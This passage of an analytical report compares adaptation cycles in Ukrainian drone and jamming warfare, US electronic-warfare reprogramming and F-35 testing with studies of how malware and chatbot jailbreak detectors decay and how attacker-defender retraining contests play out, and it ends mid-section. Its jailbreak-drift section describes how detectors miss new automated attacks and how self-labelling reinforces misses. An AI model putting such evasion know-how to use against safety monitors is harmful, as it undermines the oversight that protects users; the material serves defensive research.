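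## Jamming in Ukraine and the reprogramming of military systems

Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly had to change their drones, jammers and guided weapons, often within weeks. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, surveyed the technology in Ukraine in summer 2025 and concluded that both sides were developing new drones, and new defences against them, on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The journalist David Axe reported this estimate for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He also quoted the war correspondent David Kirichenko, who put the usual cycle at a few months and the fastest at a few weeks. Both estimates are experienced observers' judgements rather than averages calculated from cases with known dates.

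Axe gives dates for one case. In October 2025, Russian vehicles began advancing under thick fog because most Ukrainian drones carried daylight cameras that could not see through it. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day in early December and fell to four by the end of the month. If the cameras were the main reason the advance slowed, Ukraine took about two months to respond.

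### Estimates from one week to six months

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they time different things. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told a US congressional committee how long equipment lasted before Russia countered it, using figures from Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, drew on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, manufacturers and officials. Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) described in *Speed and Risk* what they saw in Ukrainian workshops and front-line units.

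| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bendett, in CEPA | Developing new drones and defenses | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Patt | A new weapon's peak effectiveness | about 2 weeks |
| Patt | Use of a radio before it needs reprogramming or replacing | about 3 months |
| Molloy | Major changes to Ukraine's long-range drones | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Schwennesen and colleagues | Turning battlefield experience into better designs | 6 months on average |
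| A drone manufacturer, in Schwennesen and colleagues | New versions from Ukrainian firms | 1 week |

A firm can make small changes every week and still need six months for a new design, so these figures do not necessarily conflict. However, the manufacturer was replying to a German competitor who had belittled Ukrainian drones, and so had a reason to emphasise speed. Bendett's range also has the same endpoints as the two figures Patt gave a year earlier, so it may partly repeat them rather than independently confirm them.

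Russian response times are harder to establish because most available accounts come from the Ukrainian side. Schwennesen and colleagues infer from captured equipment and intercepted messages that Russia innovates much more slowly but produces in larger numbers. Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Russia adapted very quickly to Ukraine's interceptor drones. Ryan travelled as a guest of Ukraine's armed forces.

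### Satellite-guided weapons

The evidence is firmer for satellite-guided weapons, because Ukraine recorded their hits. GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a jammer can easily drown them out. Excalibur, an American artillery shell, uses GPS to steer towards its target. According to Patt, 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later. At that rate, a crew would have needed about 17 shells per hit instead of one or two.

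The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments that describe a slower fall in the hit rate, from over 50% in early 2023 to under 10% several months later. The assessments were based on direct observation, but crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and many of those landed unobserved, so the final hit rate is uncertain. Both accounts still describe a collapse. The Ukrainian officials who discussed the assessments wanted to draw attention to the problem, and Ukraine was asking for upgrades.

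Ukraine began using American guided bombs called JDAMs in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming had reduced their hit rate. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant guidance system in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. If the fix took two to three months and Russia's answer took two, the bombs were exposed for 50% to 60% of the cycle. But the hit rate was above 60% for much of the year, so jamming was only partly effective even during the periods of exposure.

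Jamming affected some weapons less. The British Storm Shadow missile is harder to jam because it also navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, a small American bomb, hit their targets. But Ukraine first received the bombs in November 2023 and wrote the last assessments in April 2024, so Russia had at most about five months to respond. Ukraine also asked for old unguided rockets, which jamming cannot affect.

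### Retuning the radio links

Small attack drones usually need two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands and one to send back video. In 2023 most used command frequencies around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that by 2025 command frequencies ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front.

In spring 2024, Ukrainian engineers also introduced new software that let the command link change frequency automatically when it met interference. Schwennesen and colleagues write that Ukrainian drones stopped falling out of the sky and that Russia switched to jamming the video link. The software had changed only the frequency of the command link, and the video link was still vulnerable in 2026. Digital video is harder to jam than analogue video, but it costs more and has a longer delay. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness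 to war*, explains that a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can make an attack fail, so most front-line drones still use analogue video.

Russia's long-range drones mostly navigate by satellite and do not need a pilot. In September, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that Russia was expected to fit them with 20-element anti-jam antennas. Such an antenna combines the signals from its elements to block signals from chosen directions, and in theory n elements can cancel up to n − 1 jammers. This also changes a parameter, because the drone still depends on satellites and enough jammers in different places could defeat it.

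### Replacing the radio link with a cable

A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries commands and video, so it has no radio link to jam and emits no radio signal that would reveal its position. This design removes the vulnerable link instead of adjusting its settings. The owner of an AI model can sometimes do something similar by removing a capability that opponents exploit.

The Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians copied them a week later. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had already built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Making the drones useful to an army took much longer than copying them, because suppliers did not make the cable on a large scale until 2024 and 2025.

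The cable introduced other weaknesses. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive. The cable can also catch on trees. In Russia's Kursk region, drones that flew slowly to avoid this were easier for Ukrainian soldiers to shoot down. Ukraine also sent interceptor drones against them. Ryan reports that Russian crews responded by flying higher, repainting their drones and dodging the interceptors, and that they studied Ukrainian videos on social media to see what they faced.

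### Recognising targets on board

A drone can also carry a model that tracks the target on camera in the last part of the flight, so jamming near the target no longer stops it. Molloy describes this kind of autonomous guidance as one answer to jamming. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, published in June 2026, lists greater autonomy among the innovations that helped Ukraine.

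Onboard recognition removes the need for a radio link during the final approach, but the drone then depends on the target looking like the examples its model was trained on. Camouflage, a decoy or an unfamiliar vehicle could mislead it. This would be evasion in the same sense as rewording spam, and the side using the drone would need to retrain the model instead of retuning a radio.

Retraining requires images from the front, labelled to show which objects were real targets. In Ukraine, battlefield experience reaches developers directly, because technicians in combat units assemble and modify drones themselves and discuss problems with engineers in group chats. According to Patt, units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50% "efficiency", while those that relied on companies struggled to reach 20%. Patt does not define efficiency or say how many units the figures cover, and units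 with their own programmers may also have had better pilots. Schwennesen and colleagues warn that this way of working skips many of the usual steps for reviewing and validating a system.

### Jet-powered drones in 2026

The air war over Ukrainian cities shows how long a large-scale response can take. In early 2026 Ukraine rapidly expanded its use of cheap interceptor drones, built mainly to catch propeller-driven attack drones, which fly at up to about 185 km/h. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March. By May, interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones.

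Russia tried several responses. It had already added rear-view cameras to some attack drones, and in May Ukrainian officials confirmed that others carried jammers to use against interceptors. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* quotes an American analyst who thought the early results were mixed. Jet engines worked better. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine stopped only 50% to 60% of them over the summer. On 6 October, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* that nearly half were still getting through.

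Ukraine then recovered gradually. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, cites interception rates of 66% for October and 77.4% for the last full week of November. The share getting through had roughly halved in five months, to 23%, but was still higher than the 9% for slower drones. These figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success, and the rate varies from one attack to the next.

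Ukraine had warning. Its military intelligence service described a new jet-powered model in May, when manufacturers were already working on faster interceptors. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the threat. Even after engineers had designs, Ukraine had to refine them, mass-produce the interceptors and build the infrastructure to use them.

### How Western forces update threat libraries

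An aircraft's warning receivers and jammers recognise enemy signals and choose responses using stored data called a threat library. The US Air Force keeps these data in mission data files. When a front-line unit records an unfamiliar signal, it sends the recording to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, set up in 2021, which analyses signals at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to Breaking Defense (2023), analysts use AI to help work out how existing equipment could counter the signal, then write new mission data files in different formats for different systems and send them back to the front. One part of the wing supports four military services and 44 partners (350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, *350th Spectrum Warfare Group*).

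Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* quotes Colonel Larry Fenner, the wing's commander in 2024, as saying that military systems were once reprogrammed perhaps once or twice a year. The Air Force later updated its F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers quarterly. In 2023 Fenner's predecessor, Colonel Joshua Koslov, set a goal of reprogramming systems within three hours.

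Nine months later, after an internal exercise, Koslov said that more than half of the wing's systems met the goal. That is at least 35 of about 70, according to Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*. This is the commander's own account, and Koslov did not say which systems were fast enough. Older ones probably take longer because they have unusual software and little spare computing power.

The three hours start when the wing receives information about a new threat, so they exclude the time needed to notice and record the signal. Suppose an opponent finds a new evasion 14 days after each update. With quarterly updates, the evasion works for 76 of every 90 days, or 84% of the time. A three-hour response would cut that to 1%. If the front-line unit first needed 10 days to capture the signal, the evasion would work 42% of the time, even with the same three-hour update.

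Secrecy can add further delay. Colonel Gary Brock of Army Cyber Command complained that staff spend too much time moving data between systems with different levels of classification. In war, an opponent may also attack the communications that carry recordings to Eglin and updates back.

The wing also develops new jamming signals. In Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), Fenner said the wing had halved development time in some cases. Its staff first measure how much a signal disrupts the target. If the effect is strong enough, they test it further in simulations or on a range.

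Faster updates leave less time for such tests. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, the Air Force's own account, describes a "risk matrix" that the wing developed for wartime. It lets engineers release a file before the full technical review and tell commanders how much risk they are accepting. The commanders can then decide whether an imperfect update is better than the old file.

### What auditors found in the F-35 programme

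The F-35 fighter depends heavily on its mission data. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reported that in summer 2017 a laboratory began preparing data for a new version of the aircraft's software. The office expected the laboratory to take 12 to 15 months to produce a fully verified set, and criticised its cumbersome software and its outdated or incomplete hardware. The laboratory was preparing a complete set of data, while the three-hour goal is for adding one signal to an existing file, so the two times are not directly comparable.

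In 2020 the laboratory still could not fully test its data under realistic conditions. DOT&E also found that the F-35 programme office had cut funding for flight tests of new mission data, leaving only laboratory tests, which DOT&E considered inadequate. In 2024, one of the wing's squadrons halved the production time for the Marine Corps' F-35 data, but this does not show that the tests have improved.

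The auditors found similar problems with the F-35's main software. The programme planned a new release every six months, but DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that it repeatedly gave combat units software without enough testing. Changes meant to fix faults or add functions often damaged other functions. The programme had not paid for enough regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that a change has not broken something. The programme later lengthened the cycle to a year, but DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from 2026, shows that this did not solve the problem. The last version in the table is the first that the programme planned on the longer cycle.

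| Software version | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Months from first test flight to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 |

Operational testers filed 17 fault reports on 30R08 in the 2025 financial year, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The main software is far more complicated than a threat library, so a new mission data file should carry less risk. But the audits show that a fixed release schedule does not by itself make updates faster, and that cutting tests can leave the units that use the system to discover the faults.

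### Systems that adapt by themselves

Engineers have long wanted to avoid sending data to Eglin and back. In "cognitive" electronic warfare, a system on the aircraft would detect an unfamiliar signal, analyse it and choose a countermeasure during the flight. Koslov said in 2024 that this was still a few years away. Retraining advanced models took more computing power than an aircraft could carry, and a single aircraft might not record enough examples of a new signal to learn from. Combining recordings from many aircraft provides enough examples, but again requires a central hub.

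A more recent test shortened the cycle but still relied on people. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, flew the aircraft with a model that identified the sources of radio signals. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new signal sources, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The company developed the system on its own initiative and with its own research funds (Breaking Defense, 2026). It also reported the result itself, and the test covered recognising signals, not jamming them. The pilot could also see the existing system's identifications, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*. A pilot can therefore notice when the two systems disagree, but can't necessarily tell which is right.

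When a model can be retrained in minutes, testing becomes the slow step. To be 95% confident that an update fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure. At five minutes per simulated trial, running them one at a time would take 25 hours. In three hours, testers could complete 36 trials, which even if none failed would show only that the failure rate is probably below 8%. They could run many simulations at once, but the results would still depend on how closely the simulations match real conditions.

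A system that retrains itself in flight is harder to test, because the results of tests done before takeoff may not apply to the version that meets the enemy. An opponent could also poison the system's training by transmitting misleading signals. Developers could make its behaviour more predictable by limiting it to countermeasures already tested, but it might then have no effective countermeasure against a radar that works in a new way.

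## How detectors age on dated records

Military histories show when a countermeasure stopped working, but few concern learned models. Malware researchers have better data on how detectors age, because they keep collections of hundreds of thousands of dated files. They can train a detector on files up to a certain date, test it on later ones and track how its errors grow month by month. If the training data includes anything from after that date, the test makes the detector look better than it is.

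For years, many researchers shuffled their files regardless of date, trained detectors on some and tested them on the rest, so a detector could learn from a 2016 app before being tested on its 2014 relative. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this inflated the results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware, and rebuilt two well-known detectors. DREBIN adds up evidence from features such as the system functions an app uses, while MaMaDroid uses patterns in how those functions call one another.

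Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall R (the share of malware that the detector flags, or one minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On shuffled data, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Most errors were misses. DREBIN missed about half the malware but flagged only about 1.5% of harmless apps.

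### Conditions for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test. All training data must be older than all test data. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware.

The share of malware in the test data changes a detector's F1 score even when the detector stays the same. A hypothetical detector catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it flags 80 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, so its precision is 64% and its F1 score is 0.71. If 900 are malware, it flags 720 malicious apps and 5 harmless ones, so its precision is 99% and its F1 score is 0.89. MaMaDroid's highest published F1 score, 0.99, came from data that were 86% malware.

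To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called Area Under Time (AUT). If f₁ to f_N are a detector's scores in N successive months,

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

AUT is close to a plain average of the monthly scores, so it doesn't show when the decay happens. Over two years, a deep neural network had a higher AUT than DREBIN (0.64 against 0.58), but DREBIN was better for the first few months. An operator who retrains every month should therefore compare detectors by their first-month scores, since no model will be in use for much longer than that.

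Pendlebury and colleagues also tested monthly retraining with different numbers of new labels. Each month, they labelled the apps the detector was least certain about.

| Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN, average F1 | MaMaDroid, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

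Labelling about 30 apps a month gave DREBIN more than half of the possible improvement, and labelling 150 a month gave it 85%. Labelling every app would have meant about 100 a day, but the paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80. Even with every app labelled, MaMaDroid scored only 0.68. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

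These gains are probably larger than an operator would see. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Its verdicts take about a year to settle, but the experiment gave the detector settled verdicts every month. The experiment also left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, which are probably the hardest to classify. And nobody in the records was trying to avoid being labelled, as a live opponent might.

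### Two datasets from the same years

Even tests that meet all three conditions can give different results for how well a detector lasts. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that meet them, both of Android apps from 2014 to 2018. All five detectors tested scored higher on one dataset than on the other. In the harder dataset, new malware families (groups of closely related malicious programs) steadily replaced the old ones. The easier dataset showed no clear trend of this kind.

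The datasets also defined malware differently. An app counted as malware in the easier dataset if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, and in the harder one if at least four did. Malware that at least 15 programs flag is probably easier for a new detector to recognise too.

Dates can also be unreliable. The harder dataset used the date when an app's code was last modified. Attackers can easily change this date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also comes back into circulation years later under its original date. When Chow and colleagues drew the harder dataset again from the same source in 2025, more of its 2017 and 2018 malware belonged to families already present in 2014. Pendlebury and colleagues used the same kind of date, but they checked about 25,000 apps and found that it matched the date when VirusTotal first recorded them.

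A defender should therefore not treat a decay rate measured on one dataset as a property of the detector. Chow and colleagues add that a single cut-off date may give a lucky result, which is a reason to repeat the test with several dates.

### Android detectors from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* covers a longer period and adds simulated attacks. It divides Android apps from 2008 to 2020 into yearly slices and trains seven types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. It tests each model on other apps from its training year, on apps from other years without an update, and after retraining on all data up to a given year. Some models use static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others use counts of the system calls an app makes while running.

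Accuracy fell as the gap between training and test years grew, and it fell most for models trained on data from 2008 to 2011. The study reports these changes as trends, without a figure for each year.

They also altered the apps' features to make the models misjudge the apps. Older models lost more accuracy under attack, relative to a same-year test, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.76 for age and accuracy loss. The share of correct decisions that an attack reversed rose with age mainly for older models that used static features.

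Some of the apparent ageing may come from poor training data in the early years, and this effect is hard to separate from that of age. Only models trained in 2011 or earlier can be nine or more years old by 2020, so the largest gaps between training and testing all involve the earliest apps.

Retraining had mixed effects. The table gives the overall results for apps run on real phones:

| Features | Training data | Accuracy | Attack success |
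|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year, no updates | 86.1% | 18.2% |
| Static | All past years | 87.4% | 23.6% |
| Static | Last three years | 86.0% | 27.8% |
| System calls | One year, no updates | 78.2% | 0.2% |
| System calls | All past years | 69.3% | 2.6% |
| System calls | Last three years | 68.8% | 1.5% |

With static features, retraining on all past years slightly raised accuracy but also made the attacks more successful. Before retraining, accuracy under attack was 9.6 percentage points lower than in a same-year test, and afterward it was 1.4 points lower. But accuracy under attack rose only from 59.6% to 61.5%, so most of the narrowing seems to come from the retrained models doing worse in the same-year test. Accuracy under attack improved more for apps run on an emulator (a simulated phone), rising from 49.8% to 56.3%.

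Retraining lowered accuracy by about nine points for models that used system calls. The researchers suggest that old data can dilute what a model learns about recent apps. That cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on only the last three years did no better.

The attack's low success against system-call models does not show that these models are robust, because the attack could change each count by at most one, which often makes little difference. It also altered lists of features rather than the apps themselves, so some of the altered versions might not run as real programs.

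### Retraining only when the data change

Retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort when little has changed. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) ran 400 experiments to see how much retraining a defender could skip. They sorted malware from five Android families by date and divided each family into batches of 50. They then trained four types of model to distinguish one family from another. Some models were never updated, some were retrained from scratch for every batch, and others were updated only when a drift detector signalled that the data had shifted.

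They tried three drift detectors, none of which needs labels. One draws a boundary around most of the files in a batch and signals drift when the proportion outside it changes. Another groups the files into clusters and checks whether the clusters become more or less distinct. The third runs a statistical test for a difference between consecutive batches. The results for a small neural network were:

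| When the model was retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |
| When more or fewer files fell outside the boundary | 94.9% | about 65% |
| When the clusters changed | 94.8% | about 58% |
| When the statistical test found a difference | 93.8% | about 69% |

With the boundary method, a family with 100 batches would need about 35 retrainings instead of 100. Accuracy falls by 1.8 points, which raises the error rate from 3.3% to 5.1%, or by about half.

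The benefit of retraining is probably exaggerated. The researchers chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the test files from its own batch, so the results are an upper bound, as they acknowledge. They argue that this affects all schedules similarly, but a model replaced with every batch is always tested on the files used to choose its settings, while a model that never changes has this advantage only in its first batch. They also chose the drift detectors' settings after seeing how well each had worked, which a defender could not do in advance.

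The task is also easier in some ways than malware detection, because the data contain no harmless apps. The dates are doubtful too, since the earliest file in one family is dated 1 January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

### Jailbreaks from February to December 2023

Piet and colleagues applied the same design to 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests to chatbots. They took 3,000 of the jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where people shared them and voted on how well they worked. They drew ten for each day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining votes quickly. The other 900 came from a collection that earlier researchers had gathered from online forums and that Piet and colleagues relabelled largely by hand. The harmless requests came from a log of real conversations.

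The detector was a small language model trained on the first month. Over nine months without updates, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the period, 390 would fall in the last month, and the detector would miss about 21 of them instead of one.

Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the miss rate over the whole test period from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels did no better. Without retraining, the average miss rate varied by about two percentage points either way over ten runs, but the improvement is still clear.

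Self-labelling works when each week's jailbreaks resemble those of the week before. Suppose a detector recognises anything within 10 units of a jailbreak it has trained on, and new jailbreaks move 3 units further away each week. A fixed detector starts to miss them in the fourth week, when they are 12 units away. A detector that retrains every week on its own labels keeps up, because the new jailbreaks are only 3 units from the last ones it learned. But if a jailbreak appears 15 units from any it has trained on, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining on that label reinforces the mistake.

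Self-labelling did worse when the detector started with less training data. The next table gives miss rates for a detector that began with one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month, at a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Retraining | With correct labels | With its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Every two months | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Monthly | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Weekly | 0.2% | 2.5% |

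All three self-labelling schedules did worse than leaving the detector alone. At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly self-labelling cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, while the slower schedules made almost no difference. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so differences of about a percentage point may be chance. The gap in results between retraining on correct labels and retraining on the detector's own labels is more reliable, because it appears at all three retraining intervals.

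Reducing the amount of training also weakened the method. When the detector had a full month of initial data but retrained only on the half of the prompts with the most uncertain predictions, its miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. A version that retrained only the model's final layer had a miss rate of 4.4% when retrained on its own labels, 3.6% without retraining and 0.1% when retrained on correct labels.

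New attack methods that appeared suddenly were a much bigger problem. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two automated attack methods absent from its data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, while a separate monitor that judged prompts by their effects caught 51% and 79%. Retraining the detector on its own labels for these attacks would have taught it that most of them were harmless.

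The dataset may make drift look more gradual than it was. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website combine only 76 different texts with various harmful requests. Each text appears about 39 times on average, so the detector was often given one it had already processed. Piet and colleagues also treated the day a text had the most votes as the day it first appeared, although people had already been using it. The dates therefore reflect changes in popularity better than the arrival of new jailbreaks.

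### How much of the decay is adversarial?

None of these studies measures how much of the decay comes from opponents trying to evade detection. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* treats the changes in its records as natural drift and adds attacks separately, but does not show why the malware in the records changed. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which studies attacks on computer networks, describes drift as permanent but only "partly adversarial".

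Changes in harmless data can make a detector unreliable even if opponents do nothing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a neural network to recognise Windows malware from a file's raw bytes. It flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar software tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools missing from its training data. Another model, which used features of a file's structure, still caught 99.2% of malware in the same test. A developer who switches to a new compiler could therefore cause many false alarms in one detector and hardly affect another.

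Changes in malware are harder to interpret. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) distinguishes the arrival of new families from changes within existing ones. Malware writers often alter an existing family to avoid detection, but they may also be adding functions. A new family may be an attempt at evasion, or the work of a new criminal group with its own code. Counts of new and changed families therefore don't measure how much of the drift is adversarial.

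*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that malware authors often upload early versions of their work to public scanners and alter them until no scanner flags them. This produces adversarial drift aimed at commercial antivirus programs. The drift may also affect a researcher's detector if it relies on similar features, even though nobody has yet looked for that detector's particular weaknesses.

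Comparing features that are easy to disguise with ones that are hard to disguise might help separate the causes. Saul and colleagues trained a detector of static features on Windows files from September 2019, and its F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Their own system also used a language model to examine what each program did when it ran, and its score stayed at 0.975. This fits the idea that malware authors mostly changed how their files looked, because changing what malware does is harder.

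However, Google trained the language model, Gemini 3, years after these files appeared, so it may have learned about later malware from its training data. That would break the rule against using information from the future. In the Android study, models that used system calls were less accurate on data from other years than those that used static features. Behaviour may be a more stable guide when a detector looks for suspicious actions, as Saul and colleagues' system did, than when it only counts system calls.

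Directly measuring how much a detector decays because opponents adapt to it would require two similar detectors, one in service and one that opponents had never encountered. If neither were retrained and both were tested on the same traffic over time, the extra decay of the detector in service would be a rough estimate of this effect. The estimate would leave out evasions that work against both detectors.

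### Opponents in the records cannot react

Opponents in old records were responding to the filters of their own time, so a new detector cannot change what they do next.

Suppose the records show opponents using one evasion for 60 days because no filter at the time blocked it. A researcher's detector learns to recognise it on day 10 and gets credit for blocking it for the remaining 50 days. Real opponents who adapt in 5 days would have switched to something else on day 15, so the detector would have blocked the evasion for only 5 days.

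Dated records tend to make retraining look more valuable than it would be against opponents who react. They also tend to understate how fast a detector would decay in service, because nobody in the records was searching for its weaknesses. Neither error is certain, since a detector that makes disguises unprofitable might face fewer of them in service than the records contain.

Records are better at ruling out weak defences. A detector that loses accuracy quickly when nobody is targeting it is unlikely to last longer when someone is, and a retraining schedule too slow for the drift in the records is probably too slow for a live opponent. Records also allow fair comparisons of how many labels different methods need, as long as the labels arrive as late in the test as they would in practice.

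Dated records can help estimate the response time r, since they show how many new examples a detector needs before it recognises a new kind of attack. They cannot supply the adaptation time a for a detector that opponents have never faced, because that clock starts when opponents meet the updated model. Defenders cannot calculate exposure without the adaptation time, so a detector with a miss rate of 0.3% on old records could have almost any level of exposure in service.

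## Experiments in which attacker and defender take turns

In a staged contest, an attacker works against the defender's current model, and the defender then updates the model using what the attacker produced. If the attacker gets another turn, researchers can test whether the update still works after the attacker has responded to it, which they cannot do with dated records. However, the attackers are computer programs, and the researchers decide what information the programs have and which moves they can make.

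### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents an attacker that tries to evade Android malware detectors. It adds pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one, leaving the harmful functions intact. After each addition, it either adds more code or submits the app to the detector. It learns by trial and error, receiving a large reward for evading the detector and a small penalty for each addition or failed submission.

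This attacker first faced fixed detectors. It practised on a stand-in detector trained on different data from the real one, then had up to 20 attempts per app against the real detector, with only pass or fail as feedback. When the two detectors were of the same type, 96.6% of malicious apps got through, with an average of 3.6 attempts per app. Across all 1,764 pairings of stand-in and real detectors, most of which differed in design, features or training year, 78.8% got through. An attacker that chose its moves at random still got 59.4% through, so much of the success came from the available code and the detectors' weaknesses rather than from how the attacker chose its moves.

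To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker full access to each one, including its confidence scores, and ran 15 rounds. In each round they trained a new attacker against the current detector, added the disguises it found to the training data and retrained the detector. Disguises became harder to find, so they doubled the attacker's training every five rounds. At the end, a newly trained attacker got 9.9% of apps through on average. A simpler attack that the detectors had not trained against got 16.3% through, although it got 51.2% past one of the seven detectors. Hardening also made the detectors slightly worse at their ordinary work, lowering their average F1 score in the first month from 0.80 to 0.75.

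The protection depended on the attacker using methods the detector had trained against. In another test, the researchers ran the 15 rounds with only half of the code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half got 8.7% of apps through, but one with the full set got 91.3% through. Detectors trained against the full set let through only about 10%, so the detectors trained on half could have learned to recognise the other pieces if they had seen them. The defender had no turn to reply in this test, so the 91.3% applies to the time between the arrival of a new method and the next update. It suggests that a hardened detector can be almost defenceless during that time.

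### Ordinary updates can undo hardening

McFadden and colleagues also tested the detectors on three years of newer apps. Some detectors stayed fixed, while others were updated each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The last scheme in the table also ran a round of simulated attacks on each month's malware and trained on the results.

| Training | Average F1 | Attack success with full knowledge | Attack success with pass-or-fail answers |
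|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly labels | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening, no updates | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then monthly labels | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly labels and monthly attacks | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Fresh labels nearly doubled the average F1 score to 0.50, still far below the 0.80 of the first month, and gave almost no protection against the attacks. Hardening without updates stopped nearly every attack, but the detectors' F1 scores fell over time almost as much as they did without hardening. When hardened detectors then received ordinary monthly labels, attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, so a routine update can unintentionally weaken protection against attacks. Only monthly training on both kinds of data did well on both measures.

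The attack success rate is measured only on malware that the detectors would otherwise catch, so a very low rate does not imply a low miss rate. For example, if a detector ordinarily catches half of all malware and attacks let 0.6% of that half evade it, the detector misses 50.3% of malware in total.

The attackers in this comparison also learned their strategies at the start and never retrained. A hardened detector let through 0.1% against these fixed attackers, but the same kind of detector let through 9.9% against newly trained ones. A defender retraining on monthly labels and attacks would probably let through more than 0.6% if the attacker also retrained every month.

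### Five monthly updates to a Windows detector

A detector built to follow drift may not resist attack. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a Windows malware detector that adapts each month by learning features shared by old and new files. They made five monthly updates, each with 500 newly labelled files, and tested each version on the following month's malware. For each update, they attacked the detector, trained it on attacks and attacked it again. The attacker carried nothing it learned into the next month, so the study contains five separate exchanges.

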